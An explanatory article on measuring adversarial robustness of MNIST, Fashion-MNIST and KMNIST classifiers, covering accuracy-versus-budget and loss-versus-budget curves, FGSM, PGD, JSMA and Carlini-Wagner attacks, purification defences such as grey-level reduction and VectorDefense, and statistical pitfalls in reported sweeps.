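# Accuracy-versus-budget and loss-versus-budget curves in the evaluation of adversarial defences on MNIST-style benchmarks

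## What is measured: pixel budgets, accuracy and loss

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification the alteration is usually small, either a few pixels or a faint change to all of them, and a person still sees the same digit or shoe. A defence is a change to the model, or a processing step before it, meant to keep its answers correct. To test a defence, researchers attack a set of test images, with a limit (the budget) on how much the attack may change each one, and count how many the classifier still gets right. Repeating this at several budgets gives an accuracy curve, which plots the share of correct answers against the budget, and often a loss curve for the same images.

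Many evaluations have reported results for only one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) surveyed 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 did so. Two 2019 papers had already recommended plotting the whole curve. Göpfert and Göpfert, in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it as a replacement for point measures, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist of common evaluation errors, ranked it among the most useful diagnostics.

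### The images

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits come from samples that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected from census employees and high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel has one grey value from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is white.

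Several newer datasets copy this format, so a program written for MNIST can read them with little or no change. Fashion-MNIST (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017, *Fashion-MNIST*) has ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags, built from product photographs of the retailer Zalando. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) introduced KMNIST, which has ten characters of cursive Japanese cut from 35 eighteenth-century books. EMNIST (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017, *EMNIST*) adds handwritten letters and comes in six versions with between 10 and 62 classes, so a result on "EMNIST" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

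MNIST is the easiest of these datasets. Clanuwat and colleagues tested a small convolutional network that scored 99.06% on MNIST and 95.12% on KMNIST, and Xiao and colleagues trained a support vector machine that scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST is harder because many garments look alike at 28 by 28 pixels, even to people, whose accuracy is only 83.5%. KMNIST is harder because its Japanese characters, though legible to a trained reader, come in several unrelated written forms. Ten pixels are the same fraction of the image in every dataset, but the accuracy before an attack differs.

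### One image by hand

A classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss on an image is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so a negative margin means the classifier's answer is wrong.

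Suppose an image of a 7 has logits of 6 for "7", 3 for "9", 2 for "2" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The exponentials are 403.4, 20.1, 7.4 and seven 1s, which sum to 437.9. The probability of "7" is 403.4 / 437.9 = 0.921, the loss is −ln 0.921 = 0.08, and the margin is 3. Now suppose an attacker changes some pixels so that the logit of "7" drops to 4 and that of "9" rises to 5, and a stronger attack then raises the logit of "9" to 12.

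| Image | Logit of "7" | Logit of "9" | Margin | Probability of "7" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.921 | 0.08 |
| Attacked | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.251 | 1.38 |
| Attacked harder | 4 | 12 | −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so the last two rows each count as one error, even though the loss grows almost sixfold from one to the other. Because the loss curve plots a mean, a few images with very high loss can dominate it. If 99 images have a loss of 0.08 and one has a loss of 8.00, the mean is 0.16, double what it would be without that image, while accuracy changes by only one percentage point. Mean loss and accuracy therefore constrain each other only loosely.

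### Pixel budgets and other budgets

A pixel budget k allows the attacker to change at most k of the 784 pixels, each by any amount. It limits the L0 norm of the change, which is the number of pixels that differ. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, the L0 norm does not measure how much each pixel changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists two other widely used distances. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

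Changing ten pixels from black to white has an L0 size of 10 (1.3% of the image), an L∞ size of 1, which is the largest possible, and an L2 size of √10, about 3.16. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784, also the largest possible, an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. The two changes are similar in size under L2 but very different under L0 and L∞. An L∞ budget of 0.3 is large for MNIST, though people can often still read the digit. That budget doesn't allow even one pixel to change from black to white.

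A budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated, and a good result under one norm does not guarantee a good result under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model which withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. The other norms remain common on these datasets. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains its comparison networks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). For multiclass classification, it uses twelve L∞ budgets from 0 to 55/255, spaced most closely at the low end, where accuracy can change fast.

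### Two kinds of attack

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most harmful change within a given budget, usually by raising the loss. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) write the two as separate optimisation problems and note that neither can usually be solved exactly. Practical attacks approximate one or the other.

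The simplest way to draw a curve with a fixed-budget attack is to run the attack on the whole test set once per budget. Dong and colleagues save work by searching for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. With pixel budgets, a binary search takes about ten runs per image, because each run halves a range that starts at 784 pixels. This method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is sometimes false for real attacks.

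A minimum-norm attack needs only one run to produce the entire curve. It returns a distance for each image, and accuracy at budget k is the share of images whose distance is greater than k. Suppose the classifier gets one of ten images wrong before any attack, which counts as distance 0, and the attack needs to change 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 15, 18, 26 and 40 pixels for the rest. Accuracy is then 90% at k = 0, 60% at k = 10, 20% at k = 20 and zero at k = 40. As Scionis and colleagues stress, the distance that an attack finds can only equal or exceed the true minimum. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

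The saving does not extend to the loss curve. A minimum-norm attack is designed to stop just after the answer changes, when the margin is barely below zero, so it does not show how high the loss could have gone with the remaining pixels. Measuring a worst-case loss curve requires an attack that uses its whole budget to raise the loss.

### A published sweep

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, published both curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at pixel budgets from 0 to 55. Their defence is a purification: it tries to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. It relies on the fact that a small image has most of its content in a few coefficients of the discrete cosine transform, the transform behind JPEG compression. The algorithm alternates between estimating those coefficients and estimating which pixels someone has corrupted, and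 then passes the rebuilt image to a network trained on compressed images. The attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks pixels by means of the derivatives of the network's outputs. It was a grey-box attack, meaning that the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. These are some of the MNIST values, with accuracy in per cent:

| Pixel budget | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, defended | Loss, attacked | Loss, defended |
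|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 83.9 | 95.3 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 6.03 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 11.15 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 10.92 | 1.31 |

The results in the defended columns hold only for an attacker who is unaware of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a minimum-norm attack that targeted the defence and the network together needed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

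Two loss curves are comparable only if both average the loss in the same way. For a second, minimum-norm attack, the same paper by Bafna and colleagues lists an accuracy of 0.0% on MNIST and a loss of 0.115. This loss cannot be the mean cross-entropy defined above, because each misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69. The loss on original Fashion-MNIST images in that table is 0.035, about a tenth of the 0.36 in the budget sweep, so the software probably averaged over the ten classes as well as over the images.

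### Four cells, three lines

An evaluation of a defence has four conditions, because the attack and the defence can each be on or off. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) gives enough numbers to cover all four for MNIST. The defence passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, here trained so that the classifier's output probabilities stay the same. The attack in this example changes every pixel in one step, with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

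| | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.28% | 17.11% |
| Defence | 99.44% | 98.19% |

The figures in the right-hand column come from grey-box tests. In white-box tests, where the attacker also knows the defence, the two strongest attacks reduced defended accuracy to almost zero.

Three of the four numbers come from the paper's results table, but the fourth, 99.44%, appears only in the text. That omission is typical, because the usual plot has three lines: original images without the defence, attacked images without it, and attacked images with it. The plot leaves out original images with the defence, which would show whether the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Here it did not, and the autoencoder even corrected a few of the classifier's mistakes. Other defences blur or discard detail that the classifier needs, and Carlini and colleagues observe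 that where attacks are rare, any loss of accuracy on unmodified inputs may be too much.

A sweep that starts at budget 0 can supply the missing cell as the first point of the defended line, provided that the defence runs with the same settings throughout. The sweep by Bafna and colleagues may not meet this condition, because their algorithm takes an upper bound on the number of corrupted pixels as an input. If they set the bound to the true budget at each point, the 98.7% accuracy at budget 0 was measured with a bound of 0 and does not show how the defence performs on untouched images when the bound is 30. In practice, a defender does not know the attacker's budget and has to choose one setting for all images. Training on compressed images also lowers accuracy, by under 1% on MNIST and under 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, which the paper reports in its text but not in its plots.

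### Which way the curves can go

Worst-case accuracy can only stay level or drop as the pixel budget grows, because an attacker who may change k + 1 pixels can still make any change allowed with k. Any image that can be misclassified with a budget of k can therefore also be misclassified with a budget of k + 1. For the same reason, worst-case loss can only stay level or rise.

The measured values above break this rule. Between 50 and 55 pixels, accuracy on attacked images rises from 29.9% to 31.1% and the loss drops from 11.15 to 10.92. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rises from 19.3% to 20.3% between 35 and 40 pixels. The attack was therefore not finding the worst case. Bafna and colleagues aimed it at a randomly selected wrong class for each image, and if they drew new targets for each budget, that could alone account for changes of this size. Keeping the most damaging result for each image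 from any budget up to k would make the curve follow the rule. This gives a tighter estimate but hides a symptom of a weak attack, so the raw curve is worth printing too.

The argument also assumes that the classifier stays the same at every budget. A defence that adjusts itself to the budget is a different classifier at each point, so its worst-case accuracy may rise as the budget grows. The rule also does not apply to a defended classifier's curve from a grey-box test, because the attacker chose the changes to fool the undefended classifier.

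At budget 0 the attacker cannot change the images, so the attacked line must start at the accuracy on original images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) likewise states that the error under attack is never below the ordinary error and equals it at budget 0. An attacked line that starts anywhere else points to a mistake in the code or a different set of test images.

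Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget axis until accuracy reaches zero. Under L∞, 0.5 is a natural reference point because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it is right at most a tenth of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* discusses a defence whose inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. The paper treats that figure as a sure sign of gradient masking, meaning that the defence had made the gradients useless to the attack even though adversarial inputs existed.

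The largest possible pixel budget is 784, which lets the attacker replace the whole image, but the useful range is much shorter. The same paper cites a finding that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit on MNIST. Past that point an attacked image may no longer show the digit on its label, and high accuracy is a reason to suspect that the attack is too weak. The loss curve has no fixed end value because the loss on a single image has no upper limit. Its height depends on how large the classifier's logits can become, or on the software. For example, a program that clips probabilities at one in ten million before taking the logarithm cannot report a loss above about 16.1.

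## A seven-budget sweep on MNIST with one simple defence

A small sweep can show the typical shape of an accuracy curve. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran one on MNIST with two attacks, seven L∞ budgets and one defence as a teaching exercise. Their network has two convolutional layers, a max-pooling layer (which shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch), a hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs. After two passes through the training images, it classified 98.63% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

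### One gradient step or twenty

Both attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The simpler one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

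x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

A single step can change a model's score a lot because many small changes add up. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the step changes the score by εmn. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1 that is 78.4m, whereas turning one pixel of average weight from black to white changes the score by m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

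Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD a standard test. They started from a random point within the budget and took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. Hummel and colleagues also used a random start and steps of 0.01, but only 20 of them. They obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

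| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

The two attacks differ by nine images out of 10,000 at ε = 0.02 and by 2,773 at ε = 0.15. According to Mądry and colleagues, this happens because the loss is often nearly linear close to the original image, so one step finds almost the same change as many. Farther away, the gradient changes direction, and only PGD can adjust to this.

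Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20, so a black pixel that starts at 0 can't reach 0.30, the largest budget. This hardly matters here, because PGD accuracy at 0.30 is already 0.41%, but it could matter with a more robust network. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack does not succeed more often. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, and repeating the 100-step attack from 20 random starts lowered it to 89.3%.

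### Reading the curve

An image's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on it. Accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget, so the drop in accuracy between two neighbouring budgets is the share whose distance lies between them. Both figures depend on how well the attack finds these changes.

Accuracy under PGD falls by only 4.7 points up to ε = 0.05, because few images are that close to a wrong answer. It falls by another 87.9 points between 0.05 and 0.20, nearly half of that between 0.10 and 0.15, so most test images are at fairly similar distances from a wrong answer. Little accuracy remains beyond 0.20, and at 0.30 the model classifies only 41 images correctly, far fewer than the tenth that random guessing would get right. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attack moves each image away from its true class.

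The budget at which accuracy passes 50% is a convenient summary. For PGD, a straight line between the points at 0.10 and 0.15 gives

0.10 + 0.05 × (75.14 − 50) / (75.14 − 32.47) ≈ 0.13

The same calculation between 0.15 and 0.20 gives about 0.17 for FGSM. Someone who used only FGSM would overestimate this budget by more than a quarter.

The straight line between measured points is a guess. If accuracy never rises with the budget, the seven points show only that accuracy under PGD falls below 50% somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and at 0.12 it could be between 32% and 75%. Between 0.20 and 0.30, an interval twice as wide, accuracy can vary by less than six percentage points. Testing extra budgets is therefore most useful where the curve is steep.

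A practical method is to run a coarse sweep first, then add budgets wherever accuracy at two neighbouring budgets differs by more than, say, ten points. For the PGD curve, that would add about one budget between 0.05 and 0.10, four between 0.10 and 0.15, and two between 0.15 and 0.20. The FGSM curve is steepest later, between 0.15 and 0.20, and still drops 26 points between 0.20 and 0.30, so a grid shared by both attacks needs extra budgets there too.

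### Sixteen grey levels

As a defence, Hummel and colleagues reduced the PGD images at ε = 0.15 from 256 grey levels to 16 before classifying them. This raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack. The undefended network scores 60.20% under FGSM at the same budget, so switching the attack from PGD to FGSM raises accuracy by 27.7 points, about twice the 14.1 points gained from the defence.

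Grey-level reduction is a plausible defence on MNIST because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, the images are essentially binary, with each pixel either ink or no ink. For 16 levels, *Feature Squeezing* multiplies the pixel value by 15, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 15. Suppose an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.15. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.25, which rounds to 2, and 2/15 is 0.133. A white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.85 ends at 13/15, or 0.867, which is also 0.133 from its original value.

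If Hummel and colleagues used this rule, their defence turned most changes of 0.15 into changes of 0.133. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring points on the undefended PGD curve gives 46.7% at ε = 0.133, almost exactly the 46.56% they measured with the defence. The match is this close partly by luck, since PGD doesn't change every pixel by the full budget and the real curve is unlikely to be straight. Still, it suggests the defence did little more than reduce the attacker's budget by a ninth.

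Rounding to fewer levels removes much larger changes. With only black and white and a cutoff at 0.5, it removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a fully black or fully white pixel. *Feature Squeezing* reports 93.03% accuracy for such a filter under FGSM at ε = 0.3, on a different network. That figure, like the 46.56%, comes from a grey-box test, in which the attacker ignored the rounding.

### How precise the figures are

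The attack's random start, the choice of test images and the training run could each have affected the 32.47% accuracy. Hummel and colleagues tested the random start by repeating PGD with five seeds (the numbers that initialise a random generator). Accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, or seven images. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, also found very small differences when it repeated its standard set of attacks with four seeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. Close agreement between seeds does not prove that an attack is strong, because every run may fall short of the strongest attack by the same amount.

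The error from the finite test set is larger. If the true accuracy on digits of this kind is p, a random sample of n images gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.3247 and n = 10,000 this is 0.47 points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.5 points, and falls to 0.12 points at 98.63%. With 100 images, which *Feature Squeezing* used for most of its attack results, it would be about 5 points near 50% accuracy.

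*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise in a language model's answers from noise due to the choice of test questions. The second doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those questions. For a claim about digits in general, both matter, and their variances add. Here the total is √(0.07² + 0.47²), or about 0.47 points, so running more attack seeds would barely improve the estimate's precision.

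Hummel and colleagues trained only one network, so it is unknown how much their results depend on the training run. Evidence from other MNIST networks is mixed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then tested each network on 100 images with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. At ε = 0.007, the verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

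That figure probably overstates how much attacked accuracy would vary. Hummel and colleagues' network lost only about one point of accuracy at ε = 0.02, nearly three times that budget, so many of the images without a proof were probably safe but hard to verify within the five-minute limit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the lengths of adversarial changes on MNIST networks trained with five seeds and found that they varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed.

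However, small differences in distance matter on the steep part of the curve. If retraining made every distance 0.005 longer, PGD accuracy at ε = 0.15 would rise by about 4 points, nine times the sampling error. Changing the network's design can have a much larger effect. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, the network of Hummel and colleagues scored 1.72%, and a similar but larger one from Mądry and colleagues scored 6.4%. The seven-layer network in *Feature Squeezing* scored 54% on 100 images that it had classified correctly before the attack.

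### Comparing results on the same images

The defence received the same images that had produced the 32.47% accuracy, so the two accuracies are not independent. Easy digits tend to be classified correctly both times and hard ones incorrectly both times, and only images whose result changes affect the difference. If, of the n images, the defence corrects b that were misclassified and causes c that were correct to be misclassified, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

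Hummel and colleagues report only the difference, b − c = 1,409. The standard error of the gain would be 0.35 points if the defence spoiled no images and 0.40 if it spoiled 200. Treating the two results as independent samples would give 0.68. The choice of standard error doesn't change the conclusion for a gain of 14.1 points, but it may for small differences.

At ε = 0.02, the accuracies under FGSM and PGD differ by nine images, which is less than half a standard error if they are treated as independent samples. But suppose PGD fooled the network on nine images where FGSM failed, and the reverse never happened. If the attacks were equally strong, each of those images would be a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 9 to 0 would have a probability of 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.004. If instead PGD alone succeeded on 30 images and FGSM alone on 21, the gap would still be nine, but the probability would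 be about 0.26, which is no evidence of a difference. The published percentages fit both cases, so an evaluation should save the result for every image.

This comparison is McNemar's test. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, recommends the exact coin-toss version when b and c are small (below roughly 50), and considers the test a good choice when researchers can train a model only once. The result applies to this trained network and cannot show whether the defence would help as much after retraining.

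### What the study did not measure

Hummel and colleagues do not report accuracy on original images with the defence, but the defence probably lowers it only slightly. Rounding to 16 levels moves a pixel by at most 1/30, and even the black-and-white filter in *Feature Squeezing* lowered accuracy on original images only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

They also tested the defence at just one budget, and the rounding rule suggests that others would have given quite different results. The table below applies the rule to black and white pixels at the edge of the budget and reads the expected accuracy off the undefended PGD curve, in per cent:

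| Budget ε | Change after rounding | PGD, no defence | PGD, defence (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 94 | 88 |
| 0.15 | 0.133 | 32 | 47 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 6 | 6 |

At ε = 0.05 the defence should do harm, because a value of 0.05 rounds up to 0.067. At 0.20 it should have no effect. These predictions are rough, but a sweep with the defence over the same seven budgets would have tested them with almost no extra work. If they are right, the 14-point gain at 0.15 depends largely on where that budget falls between two grey levels.

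The study does not report loss either, but it gives the network's confidence for one image. The network assigned a probability of 0.9986 to the correct "7" before the attack and 0.7069 to a wrong "1" after FGSM at ε = 0.15. That left at most 0.2931 for "7", so the loss on that image rose from 0.001 to at least 1.23. A loss curve would have been most informative at ε = 0.30, where both attacks bring accuracy so close to zero that accuracy can no longer show how much more damage PGD does.

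Finally, the sweep did not include an attack on the network and the rounding together. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran such an attack on a different MNIST network, with images rounded to 16 grey levels. It succeeded on every image, with an average L2 change of 1.39, compared with 1.38 without the defence.

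## VectorDefense: accuracy that rises as the attacker gets more pixels

One published sweep on MNIST has accuracy curves that rise with the attacker's pixel budget, although a larger budget should never help the defender. *VectorDefense* (Kabilan, Morris and Nguyen, 2018) tested four purification defences against two grey-box attacks at six budgets, from 8 to 48 pixels in steps of 8. Under one of the attacks, three of the four defences did better at the larger budgets. This is partly because of how that attack uses its extra pixels, and the choice of which images to score may also have contributed.

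### Two ways to choose the pixels

The first attack is JSMA, which Bafna and colleagues also used. It comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attacker picks a wrong class as the target and then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up the derivatives of the target's score (α) and those of all the other scores (β).
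3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest −αβ.
4. Turn both pixels white and remove them from the search.

The attack works with pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first would slightly raise the other classes and the second would lower the target. Their summed derivatives, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions.

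The original version stops as soon as the network classifies the image as the target class. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. It never reverses a change, so it can waste pixels on early picks. Kabilan and colleagues removed the early stop, so their version keeps adding white pixels until it has used the whole budget, even if the network already misclassifies the image.

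The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with permission to change all 784 pixels and gives that permission up one pixel at a time. In each round, an inner attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, highest other logit − target's logit)

The first term keeps the change small in L2, the second is zero once the target class has the highest logit, and c sets the balance between them. The attack then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the derivative of the second term. It returns the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freezes it there. The standard version repeats this until the inner attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example. The version in the sweep stops when the number of unfrozen pixels equals the budget. If it finds no adversarial example at that budget, it returns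 the original image.

The two attacks therefore use spare pixels differently. JSMA turns them white, while the Carlini-Wagner attack uses them to make the whole change fainter.

### Tracing a digit

VectorDefense redraws each image as a set of smooth outlines before passing it to the network. It first turns every pixel black or white. A tracing program called Potrace then finds the borders between black and white regions, and the defence drops speckles of fewer than five pixels. Potrace fits a polygon with as few edges as possible to each remaining border and rounds the polygon into curves. A drawing program converts the curves back into a 28 by 28 image.

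Kabilan and colleagues compared VectorDefense with three other defences. Grey-level reduction here leaves only black and white. Image quilting replaces each patch of 4 by 4 pixels with one picked at random from the ten most similar patches in the training images. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to turn random numbers into realistic digits. It searches for the generated digit closest to the input and classifies that digit instead.

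Before the sweep, the researchers ran the standard attacks, without a chosen budget, on 1,000 test images. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Original images | Carlini-Wagner L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grey-level reduction | 99.3 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Quilting | 99.3 | 47.2 | 65.0 |
| VectorDefense | 98.6 | 60.0 | 94.0 |
| Defense-GAN | 98.3 | 94.0 | 93.0 |

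Under four other attacks, which spread small changes over many pixels, every defence scored above 91%. The L0 attacks are harder to undo because a pixel that has changed fully from black to white stays white after rounding. VectorDefense works well against JSMA, probably because JSMA only adds white pixels and many of them are isolated specks. The Carlini-Wagner attack also erases parts of the digit, which tracing can't restore. Defense-GAN can restore them because its generator produces whole digits.

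### Fainter changes are easier to remove

In the sweep, the three hand-designed defences (all except Defense-GAN) became more accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack as the budget grew. Kabilan and colleagues attribute this to the average change per pixel, which shrinks as the attack changes more pixels.

For example, suppose the attack must raise the target's logit by a fixed amount and every pixel contributes equally. If changing 8 pixels requires a change of 0.9 in each, changing 48 requires only 0.15 in each. The inner attack would produce the 48-pixel change because its L2 size is smaller, 1.04 rather than 2.55. A filter that rounds pixel values at 0.5 would turn black pixels raised to 0.9 white, leaving the 8-pixel attack in place, but would return those raised to 0.15 to black, removing the 48-pixel attack entirely.

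An attacker who knew about the filter would change only 8 of the 48 allowed pixels, so the filter's worst-case accuracy is no better at 48 pixels than at 8. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of masked gradients, including an attack whose success does not grow with the budget. Here the cause is simpler. The attack was designed to fool the undefended network with the smallest possible change, and a defence removes small changes most easily.

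### Scoring only the successful attacks

The choice of images can also make the curve rise. Kabilan and colleagues generated 1,000 attacked images with each attack but scored the defences on only 80 successful ones. An attack counted as successful if the network predicted the target class and the attack used exactly the stated number of pixels.

Accuracy without a defence is therefore zero at every budget from 8 to 48, whatever the attack's real success rate. The point at budget 0 is the accuracy on original images, so the first segment of each line connects two different quantities.

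The attack's success rate probably changes a lot over this range. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* uses a comparison figure of about 15 pixels for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended MNIST network, so the attack should succeed on few images at 8 pixels and on many at 48. An image that is misclassified after changes to only 8 pixels may have been an ambiguous digit to begin with, and a defence may struggle to recover its correct label. At 48 pixels the successes also include clear digits, which are easier to recover.

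To see how this can affect a curve, suppose the network classifies all 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, and the defence causes no errors on images where the attack fails.

| | 8 pixels | 48 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 50 | 900 |
| Successful attacks that the defence repairs | 25 | 720 |
| Accuracy on successful attacks | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on all images, no defence | 95% | 10% |
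| Accuracy on all images, with defence | 97.5% | 82% |

From 8 to 48 pixels, accuracy on successful attacks rises by 30 points while accuracy on all images falls by 15.5. Both figures are correct, but only accuracy on all images measures how often the defended classifier is right. In this example, accuracy on successful attacks equals the share of lost accuracy that the defence restores, which is 2.5 of the 5 points lost at 8 pixels (50%) and 72 of the 90 lost at 48 (80%).

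The description of the sweep does not specify whether the 80 examples at each budget came from the same digits and target classes. If they did, the rise in accuracy comes from the fainter pixel changes alone. But the sample would then include only digits that the attack can get misclassified by changing as few as eight pixels, and the results would be weak evidence about more robust digits. Either way, 80 images give a standard error of up to 5.6 points, so small differences between neighbouring budgets could be sampling noise.

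### Scoring every image and carrying successes forward

The remedy is to score all test images at every budget, including those on which the attack failed, and to keep counting an image as an error once any smaller budget has produced one. Let eᵢ(j) be 1 if the defended classifier gets image i wrong after an attack with j pixels, and 0 if it gets it right. The accuracy at budget k over n images is then

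A(k) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ max eᵢ(j), with the maximum over all tested budgets j ≤ k

The maximum should also include budget 0, because a defence can make the classifier mislabel an original image. The resulting accuracy curve can't rise as the budget grows, and computing it requires no extra attack runs.

In the invented example, the defence fails on 25 images at 8 pixels and on 180 at 48. If the 25 are among the 180, accuracy at 48 pixels stays at 82%. If the groups do not overlap, the 205 errors lower accuracy to 79.5%. The correction is small here, but it would be large for the black-and-white filter above, which fails at 8 pixels and succeeds at 48.

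The same rule can combine attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend finding the most damaging attack for each image before averaging. In this sweep, an image would count as correct at 40 pixels only if the defence had withstood both JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack at that budget and every smaller one tested. This method assumes the attacker can try several altered versions of an image and see which one works. An attacker who must submit a single version without knowing the defence would do less damage, so an evaluation should state which case it measures.

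### When the attacker knows the defence

Carrying successes forward to larger budgets corrects the counting, but the attacks are still computed without taking the defence into account. An adaptive attack needs the gradient of the defence and the network together, and tracing has no useful gradient. Rounding doesn't have one either. If a pixel goes from 0.20 to 0.21, the filter still outputs black, so the derivative is zero.

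Athalye and colleagues solved this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the defence and f the network. The attack runs the real defence and the real network forwards to see what the answer is. When it computes the gradient, it treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This works when g(x) is close to x, which is what purification aims for. In the rounding example, the network's gradient may show that a lighter pixel would help. The attack then gradually raises the pixel from 0.2, although the filter's output doesn't change until the pixel passes 0.5 and the filter turns it white. For defences with a random element, such as quilting, the attack also averages the gradient over several random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

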